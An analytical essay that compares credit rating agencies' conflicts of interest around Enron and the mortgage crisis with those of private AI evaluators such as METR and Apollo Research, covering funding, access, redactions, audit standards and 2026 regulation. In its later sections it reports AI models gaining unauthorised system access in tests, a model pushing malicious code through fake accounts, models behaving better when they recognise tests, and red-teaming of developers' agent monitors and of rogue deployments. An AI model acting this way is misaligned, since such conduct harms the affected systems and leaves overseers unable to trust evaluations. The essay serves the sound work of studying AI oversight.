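For the rating agencies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required only a study by the SEC. The resulting report, published in January 2003, raised concerns about conflicts of interest, oversight and barriers to new competitors, but changed no rules.

In 2009 the accounting researchers Mei Cheng and Monica Neamtiu found that corporate credit ratings had become timelier, more accurate and less volatile after the scandals. They attributed this to public criticism and the threat of regulation. If they were right, the agencies could have produced better ratings before Enron failed but lacked the incentive. The finding also weakens the agencies' argument that investors must accept slow ratings in return for stable ones.

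The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the SEC's informal method of choosing NRSROs with registration. It required the agencies to disclose their conflicts of interest, their procedures and how their ratings had performed, and gave the SEC the power to examine them for compliance. Registration was also supposed to bring in competitors. Egan-Jones is now an NRSRO, but in 2024 the three large agencies still had 91% of the industry's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service. The SEC issued its first rules under the act in June 2007, after the agencies had rated most of the mortgage bonds that were about to fail.

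### Why the mortgage ratings were a harder test

Banks created these bonds by pooling thousands of home loans and selling the right to the borrowers' payments in layers. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans and the top layer is worth $80 million. The top layer's owners lose nothing until losses on the pool exceed $20 million. If borrowers default for unrelated reasons, losses that large are very unlikely, so the top layer can earn a AAA rating even though many of the loans are risky. But if house prices fall everywhere at once, borrowers default together, and losses can reach the top layer.

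Annual sales of private mortgage bonds reportedly grew from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006. The agencies initially rated many of these bonds AAA, the top of the scale, whereas Enron's debt had started lower. They later cut those AAA ratings, often to below investment grade.

The conflict of interest was much greater for mortgage bonds and similar products than with Enron, which had supplied a tiny share of Moody's revenue and could hardly have dismissed the agency. These products reportedly brought in 53% of Moody's revenue by early 2007, and a small group of banks arranged most of them. Twelve banks accounted for about 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in a sample that the SEC examined in 2008. An agency typically collected its full fee only if the bank chose it and the deal went ahead. A bank could therefore show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the most lenient.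 An agency that insisted on tougher terms could lose that fee immediately and risk losing many more.

Internal messages show some of this pressure. Frank Partnoy, the law professor behind the "regulatory licence" argument, recounts a lawsuit over Cheyne Finance, an investment vehicle created in 2005 (Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*). S&P's lead analyst wrote to a colleague that he had trouble explaining how the agency had reached its numbers "since there is no science behind it". A Morgan Stanley executive effectively pressed S&P to raise its rating on part of the debt from BBB to A. The judge found enough evidence for a jury to infer that the agencies had not believed their own ratings, but the case ended in a settlement.

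Bias was one cause among several. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agencies' models left out periods of falling house prices, and that many respected observers also expected prices to hold up. As with Enron, the agencies relied on information from others, and fraud by borrowers and careless lending had corrupted the loan data. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds reportedly held up better, which is consistent with Cheng and Neamtiu's results. The improvement after Enron had not extended to mortgage securities, where the agencies had the most to gain from leniency.

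### How the agencies escaped liability

The Dodd-Frank Act tried to hold the agencies accountable for careless ratings. It abolished Rule 436(g), which had exempted NRSROs from the liability that other experts face when a company quotes them in a public offering.

But companies now needed the agencies' consent to quote their ratings, and the agencies refused. Most companies could leave the rating out and let investors find it elsewhere, but SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans, to disclose the ratings on which their sales depended. The refusal threatened to shut down that market.

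Partnoy describes this as a game of chicken in which "the SEC blinked first". On 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the act, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would take no action if it omitted the ratings from its prospectus. The permission was due to expire after six months, but the SEC extended it indefinitely. It was still in effect in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

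The liability therefore exists in law, but an agency can avoid it by withholding consent. The SEC's concern was reasonable, since a shutdown would have cut off lending for cars and homes while the economy was still weak. The agencies' threat worked because too much of the market depended on their ratings for the government to risk losing them, and few rivals could have replaced them.

Congress also said the agencies should face the same enforcement and penalties under securities law as auditors and analysts. Partnoy found that investors had brought no major new case against the agencies by early 2017. S&P did pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over ratings it issued before the crisis, and Moody's settled in 2017.

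Partnoy, who had campaigned for stronger reforms of the agencies, considers nearly all of those adopted a failure. He cites a 2015 study by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, which found that after the Dodd-Frank Act the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades were less informative to investors. Some commentators blame the burden of regulation, since an agency under scrutiny may prefer to be too harsh, but Partnoy doubts that this was the cause.

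### Private information and the investment-grade line

The act also removed the agencies' exemption from Regulation FD, the rule that bars companies from giving important information only to selected outsiders. This had little effect because companies could still share such information with anyone who agreed to keep it secret, as the SEC noted in a footnote when it deleted the exemption in September 2010. The agencies adjusted their policies and continued to receive confidential information. Moody's chief executive had told Congress in 2009 that the agency could work without the exemption, as it had for 90 years before the rule existed.

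A real ban on selective disclosure might have helped in Enron's case. If Enron had been required to publish its "kitchen sink" presentations, short sellers could have compared them with later filings and noticed that Fastow's partnerships were missing. Enron might also have told the agencies less, but that would have been a small loss.

Congress had more success in removing ratings from federal rules. Bank regulators now expect banks to assess bonds themselves, and banks may use ratings only as part of that assessment. The SEC replaced the minimum rating for money market funds with a requirement that fund boards judge the risk themselves. The Congressional Research Service reports that most federal agencies have made such changes.

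Partnoy found many gaps. Federal highway loans still required investment-grade ratings from two agencies, and in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission wrote a new rule with a cutoff at BBB-. The act did not reach state law, foreign rules or investors' own policies. Los Angeles County still set minimum ratings for its investments in 2016. California's largest public pension fund had tightened its policy in 2015 so that only ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch counted. Using a ready-made cutoff is easier than assessing every bond, which takes staff and exposes them to blame.

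When the Federal Reserve set up lending programmes for companies early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it used the same cutoff, requiring investment-grade ratings from major NRSROs. It had to sort many borrowers quickly, and no other measure was as widely available.

### Issuer-pays and the dispute over private credit

Issuers still pay the agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study alternatives, including one in which an independent process would randomly assign an agency to each new mortgage bond or similar product. This would stop a bank from choosing the most lenient agency. But SEC staff warned in 2012 that banks could still buy additional ratings from agencies they preferred, and the SEC did not pursue the idea. In 2020, an advisory committee suggested that bondholders should approve the issuer's choice of agency.

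The SEC now supervises the agencies more closely. Its Office of Credit Ratings, which opened in 2012, examines every NRSRO each year. Half of an agency's directors must be independent, and analysts have to pass exams. But the office usually withholds the names of agencies that break the rules, so a violation does little harm to their reputations. In 2015 it reported that one large agency had repeatedly used the wrong methods for mortgage bonds and similar products. Partnoy requested the agency's name under freedom of information law but didn't get it. The SEC's report of February 2024 listed nine failures to adequately manage conflicts of interest.

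The latest dispute concerns private credit, in which investment funds and insurers lend directly to companies instead of buying bonds on the public market. *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit’s Vulnerabilities* (Segram, 2026) summarizes the dispute. In late 2025 Colm Kelleher, chair of the bank UBS, accused the insurance industry of "ratings arbitrage", and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the big agencies whether they had inflated recent ratings. Research from Columbia Business School suggests that privately rated bonds suffer losses twice as often as public bonds with the same grade.

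If that result holds, an insurer can own a riskier bond with the same letter grade. The cause could be leniency, poor information or the difficulty of rating small borrowers. The Dodd-Frank Act did not change the references to ratings in the state laws that govern American insurers, so insurers, like the companies that pay for ratings, have a reason to want high grades. Insurers would have that reason even if investors paid for the ratings.

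### Would the reforms have changed Enron's case?

Under the new rules, Lehman could not have paid Gross for helping its bankers with deals, and Merrill's bankers would have had less influence over Olson's successor. Some analysts would probably have moved to "neutral" sooner. But even Bernstein, which had no banking business, had rated Enron a buy, so removing the conflict of interest would not have made fifteen analysts sceptical.

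The changes most likely to have exposed Enron earlier dealt with companies' accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to disclose important off-balance-sheet arrangements and required the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, which it had not done with Enron's. Accounting rule-makers also replaced the old 3% test in 2003. These changes would have made Chewco and the Raptors harder to hide. They would have done less to expose the prepays, which Enron kept on its balance sheet but mislabeled.

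Under the Dodd-Frank Act, an investment-grade rating would have mattered to Enron almost as much as it did in 2001. The Act did not prohibit the rating triggers in Enron's private contracts, and no law required its trading partners to deal with a company rated junk. Moody's would still have had to decide whether to cut Enron's rating to junk, the same decision it faced on 8 November 2001.

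## Who pays private AI evaluators, and what are they allowed to see?

An AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI knows far more than its customers or any government about how it trained its models, how they behaved in internal tests and where its safeguards failed. It keeps much of this secret because the details could help competitors or criminals. Private AI evaluators are non-government organisations, independent of the developer, that test its models or review its safety claims. They have seen confidential material that the public has not, so the public has to take their conclusions partly on trust, as investors did with the rating agencies in 2001.

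The comparison with rating agencies is an inference from how private AI evaluators work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws more on financial auditing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has likened evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But auditors and bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas a private AI evaluator mostly sees what the developer agrees to show it, as Moody's did with Enron.

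### Donations, fees and free computing

METR, an American nonprofit, studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading developers. However, it uses a large quantity of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

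Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, charges developers. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks for a fair market price, at least until the field finds a better arrangement. It refuses pay that depends on the result and any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

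| | Money from the company judged | Other benefits | Access it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies, 2001 | Rating fees | Little beyond the fees | Forecasts and other private figures |
| Sell-side analysts, 2001 | None directly | Banking fees for the analyst's employer | Answers to questions, returned calls |
| METR, 2026 | None | Free tokens | Unreleased models and internal documents |
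| Apollo Research, 2025 | Market-rate fees | None allowed | Whatever the client supplies for the work |

Apollo's arrangement is closest to the issuer-pays model, in which bond issuers pay for their own ratings. That model raised S&P's bond ratings by about a fifth of a category in the 1970s. Apollo's ban on pay that depends on the result removes the worst incentive rating agencies had with mortgage bonds, where they typically earned the full fee only if the deal went ahead. But a developer that dislikes a report can still hire another evaluator next time. The published norms don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one client, and the larger that share, the more losing the client could hurt Apollo.

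They also leave open whether a client can block a report. Apollo starts each project at its highest level of secrecy and must justify sharing more widely, because some of its findings could be dangerous if misused. This is sensible for findings that show how to misuse a model, but it means outsiders can infer very little from Apollo's silence about a model.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model. Merrill Lynch did not depend on Enron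 either, but the pressure there came from a few bankers whose own business did. Accenture's independence therefore depends on whether the people who sell work based on Claude have any influence over the people who evaluate Claude.

### Is METR independent?

Gyges (2026) makes the fullest case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that it is not. Tokens are the main product developers sell, so a large free supply is worth a lot of money even if METR never resells any. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its office is in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

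Gyges also traces some of METR's money to investors in Anthropic. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. That programme got the money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

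The argument about donors is the weakest. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it was about a seventh of the total, and it came through an intermediary. The argument includes nothing like Fastow's call to Merrill. METR's reserves also give it some freedom. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per employee per year, $71 million would fund a staff of roughly 35, the number Gyges counts, for about four years.

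The tokens matter more, though perhaps less for their price than for the access that comes with them. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR could still pay to use released models like any other customer, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or the developer's internal records. Gyges ranks Anthropic's ability to end METR's access last among the objections. The Enron record suggests it belongs near the top, since stock analysts feared losing access to managers even though Enron paid the analysts nothing.

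### What METR did to keep its access

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning those models write before answering. The companies also told METR in confidence how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

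METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations with the companies shaped the project. Each company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

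Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. But whether a claim is defensible is a matter of judgement, and an organisation that needs the company's cooperation next year may judge more cautiously than one that doesn't. An analyst who hoped Enron would keep answering questions may have done the same. The option to leave quietly is more troubling. Readers know of the four companies that stayed, but they could not have found out if another had withdrawn when it saw where the assessment was heading. Similarly, when banks dropped coverage of Enron, their buy ratings were no longer counted, and nobody had to say "sell".

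A reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation. None of the three rating agencies made a comparable admission about Enron before it failed. METR's candour lets readers take into account the pressure that this dependence puts on the evaluator, though it doesn't remove that pressure.

### The October 2026 review

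Anthropic's access terms for METR changed several times in 2026.

| METR's work | What it could use | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Internal models at four developers and confidential information about them | Redact its own information or leave quietly, but not veto the report |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
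| Assessment of research acceleration, November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

The October review covered part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended (misalignment). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight, because the reviewers had only the internal version of that report. Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

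METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low as of July 2026. But it thought the risk was low because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, which is less reassuring than if good safeguards or training were the reason. It found the report far from ruling out misalignment, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

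METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they persuaded it that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Enron, by contrast, gave Fitch figures that matched the published ones, and its private presentations left out the most important partnerships. A developer that hands an evaluator unflattering material is behaving much better than Enron did, but METR could not tell from a single document what Anthropic had failed to notice or had left out of both versions.

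### The November 2026 assessment

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company could not veto their conclusions. The team is small for a company with thousands of employees, but Fitch's analyst covered Enron along with thirteen other companies.

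On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can test the results.

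Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

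Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn from a detailed account of which methods worked. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might disagree with METR about this evidence, but they can't see it. S&P's audience was in a similar position on 2 November 2001, when S&P said it was confident that Enron held no more surprises. S&P did not explain how little basis it had for that confidence, whereas METR told its readers how much was missing.

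METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, used the same access to check Anthropic's account. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that disagreement.

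METR has also shown how a review changed in response to the company. METR (2026) published its original review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which found the company's conclusion inadequately supported, and an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. An appendix sets out the differences. By contrast, when Moody's reversed its decision on Enron, the public had to wait until January 2003 for Senate staff to explain what had happened.

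METR has also redacted material in its earlier work with other developers. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it left out of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers can judge omissions more easily from a list like this than from a statement that something is missing.

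### When the developer pays for the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Two disputes show how a developer's money or privileges can make a benchmark's results hard to interpret. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult original mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

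Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, except a set that Epoch was holding back, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director at Epoch, said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with the contributors.

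Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have given its model more computing power, and that the two tests used different sets of problems. These are fair explanations for the difference in scores, and the later test was a useful check. The secrecy did more damage than the payment because readers can't allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about, whereas investors at least knew that Enron paid for its ratings.

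The second dispute concerned Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the ranking let a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models.

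Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good, but chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. In practice the versions differ, so a developer may also be choosing a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis and denied that submitting more versions than rivals gives a developer an unfair advantage.

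Meta's case also showed that the tested version can differ from the one people get. In April 2025, an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation reached second place. The version the public could download ranked far lower when the operators tested it. Banks sought favorable ratings for mortgage bonds by showing a deal to several agencies and hiring the most lenient. A developer that can test in private can seek a favorable result from just one evaluator by repeatedly changing the product.

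### Testing the model itself

An AI evaluator can put a model in a difficult situation thousands of times, whereas no rating agency could put Enron through a cash crisis to see what would happen. The evaluator can also attack the developer's safeguards. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, run with a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research, had also revealed several.

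Even the prospect of outside scrutiny can reveal problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. S&P never asked Enron for a list of its derivatives that worked like loans, so Enron's staff never had to compile one for S&P.

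The same incidents show that the tests themselves can be faulty. All four happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, where a set-up mistake gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as evaluators' access.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, which is a harder problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it does not recognise as tests, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests will make the estimate more precise but will not correct this bias. People at Enron chose to deceive the agencies, whereas a model could mislead its evaluator without anyone at the developer intending it, and could mislead the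 developer too.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its developer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation in its risk report that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Reading a model's raw reasoning may help, since models sometimes mention the test there, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

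The developer also decides much of what the evaluator gets to test. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Even an honest and competent evaluator may have only a few days to test, or may be given an early version that differs from the model on sale.

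### The standards AVERI proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed attempt to fix these weaknesses. Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, led the paper, and its many co-authors include three people from METR and two from Apollo Research. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, although the paper also proposes rules that would constrain them. The paper recommends auditing the whole company instead of a single model, because harm can come from poor security, bad decisions or models that the company uses only internally.

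The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). AAL-1 is the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, according to the paper. A developer as dishonest as Enron might therefore get past an evaluator that met the paper's near-term standard.

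Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, and the records of its safety decisions. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the verdict.

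The paper's safeguards for auditor independence address several failures from the history of rating agencies. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they judge, but its main recommendations don't settle on one. This is unsurprising, since issuers still pay the rating agencies more than fifty years after Moody's began charging them.

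The paper also proposes a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise company auditors after Enron and other scandals. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors' published conclusions would come with conditions and would lapse automatically when those no longer held, for example because the developer had changed the model. Enron's rating of 9 November 2001 depended on the Dynegy merger, but it had no condition that would make it lapse if the merger failed.

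METR already meets some of these standards, particularly by disclosing its funding and describing redactions. But the terms of its work varied in 2026, which shows how far the field is from standard contracts. In May, METR published an industry-wide report without needing any company's approval, while in October Anthropic could have vetoed a review.

### Scorecards without private access

Some organisations avoid depending on developers by working mainly from public information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. The panel uses published documents and survey answers from companies that choose to respond. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the seven companies, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep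 control of AI that is more capable than people.

The institute has no access to lose, so it can rank companies openly, something METR tried to avoid. It is closer to Chanos and Off Wall Street, who worked from Enron's public filings. Like Chanos, it has a reason to be critical, since low grades support its case for stricter control. Readers can check its evidence, as McLean's readers could check hers.

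But a panel producing this kind of scorecard can judge only what a company publishes or chooses to answer. It can confirm that a developer has a policy for monitoring its agents, but not that the monitoring works. In its October review, for instance, METR lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring because of examples that were missing from the public report. A panel can still give a low grade to a developer that refuses to publish something important.

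## Could a private AI evaluator afford to publish a damaging verdict?

A low grade on a public scorecard may embarrass a developer, but it doesn't cancel the developer's contracts. Moody's had a harder decision on 8 November 2001, because a junk rating could have made $3.3 billion of Enron's debt fall due and ended its merger. AI evaluations would become similarly hard to publish if laws or contracts attached large automatic consequences to a single threshold between "safe" and "unsafe". None of the rules in the table does this yet, but all of them give outside assessments a formal role.

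| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the outsider assesses | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December | Whether a company's controls work as intended | Nothing specified |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign; EU enforcement powers began on 2 August | The model's risks | Officials may investigate, restrict the model or fine the company |
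| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 | Whether the developer complies with the act | The attorney general may sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September; criteria for auditors due by 2028 | Risks of an AI system, if its developer wants an assessment | A court may consider the audit as evidence |

### What depends on an outside assessment

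President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the accord in September 2026. It commits each company to having an independent auditor or evaluator check that its controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A weak control could pass that check if it works as the company designed it. As reported, the accord does not require companies to publish the findings.

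*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are to hire their auditors by 31 December, but minimum standards for the controls are not due until a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise for now just by signing a contract.

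An outside evaluation can have larger consequences in Europe. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exemptions for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The requirement stayed in the code despite talk of removing it, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Developers must also submit a report that covers external evaluations before releasing a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

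The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A damaging evaluation could therefore cost a developer a great deal, but only if officials acted on it. It could also affect later models, because a developer cannot claim that a new model is "similarly safe" to one that failed.

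Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. The requirement will apply to developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors will judge whether a developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework. A clean audit therefore won't mean that the auditor found the model safe. The maximum penalty is $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Lawsuits may worry developers more. The law firm Cooley warns in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that audit reports could give regulators a "roadmap" to a company's failings and become evidence against it in court.

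### How a line could form

The original plan for California's SB 813 would have given evaluators' verdicts much more legal weight. Fathom, the organisation behind the bill, wanted to let developers seek certification from an "independent verification organisation", a private body that checks whether they meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would get some protection from liability, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes. That protection could be worth far more than an evaluator's fee. Losing the certificate would then be expensive even if nobody learned anything new about the model, much as a high bond rating saved a company money whether or not it gave investors new information.

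The final law mostly avoids this. It lets the state designate expert auditors as verification organisations but does not require developers to use them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Technology trade associations had still opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. Virginia is studying a licensing system.

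Official lists like these can later be put to other uses. The SEC created the NRSRO status for one rule on brokers' capital, but by 2002 dozens of other laws and regulations relied on it. California's law at least requires the state to publish its criteria for designating auditors, which the SEC never did for the agencies. But another state, a government purchasing office or a bank could still accept only models approved by a California-designated body.

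OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework that would require outside audits, among other things, and include a "procurement gate", which would presumably make sales to the government depend on meeting the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan reads like a list of obligations but is really a sequence, and that OpenAI has not stated the early steps. The order matters for evaluators too, because if the gate came before reliable tests, a developer could lose government business over a result that nobody knew how to interpret.

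Insurance could turn an evaluator's verdict into a pass/fail cutoff without any new law. Suppose insurers refused to cover businesses that used a model unless an evaluator had approved it, and those businesses' contracts required them to have insurance. One damaging verdict could then force thousands of them to stop using the model in the same week. Each clause would be reasonable by itself, but the evaluator might not know how many such clauses existed. The rating agencies likewise learned of Enron's $690 million trigger only after S&P had set it off.

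Secrecy makes such surprises more likely. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the US government finished a voluntary framework for advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it. An evaluator that has not seen the framework cannot tell how much its own findings might influence officials. The government's response can be severe. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress.

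### A hypothetical verdict

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion a month. Its share price already reflects the planned release, and several large customers have signed contracts that begin only if an outside evaluator finds the model's safeguards adequate. The evaluator earns $15 million a year, including $3 million from this developer.

Just before the release, after three weeks of tests, the evaluator finds signs that the safeguards miss one kind of attack. It thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw, which would cause $10 billion in damage, mostly to people who never used the model. Another month of testing would show whether the flaw exists and let the developer fix it.

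If the evaluator publishes its doubts and the release is delayed, the developer loses $1 billion. The delay avoids a 20% chance of $10 billion in damage, an expected $2 billion, so the warning is worth its cost. But four out of five such warnings would prove unnecessary, and each of those would appear to have cost a client $1 billion for nothing. Even a correct warning would bring the evaluator little credit, because the developer would fix the flaw and no disaster would occur. Chanos made money when Enron's shares fell, but the evaluator has no comparable reward and may lose a fifth of its income.

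An evaluator with serious doubts about a model could say nothing until it has finished testing. This does little harm if the developer also delays the release. It spares the developer a false alarm and gives it time to fix any flaw before attackers hear of it. But if no law or contract requires a delay, the developer may release the model on schedule. People would then use it without knowing about the evaluator's doubts, like the investors who bought Enron's bonds in the week after Moody's reversed its decision.

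The evaluator's easiest choice would be to call the safeguards "adequate" and mention the attack under further work. The contracts would begin, and a careful reader could still find the warning, just as one could find the hints that accompanied Enron's BBB- rating. If the attack later succeeded, old drafts and messages might show how worried the evaluator had been. But the evaluator estimates an 80% chance that the flaw does not exist.

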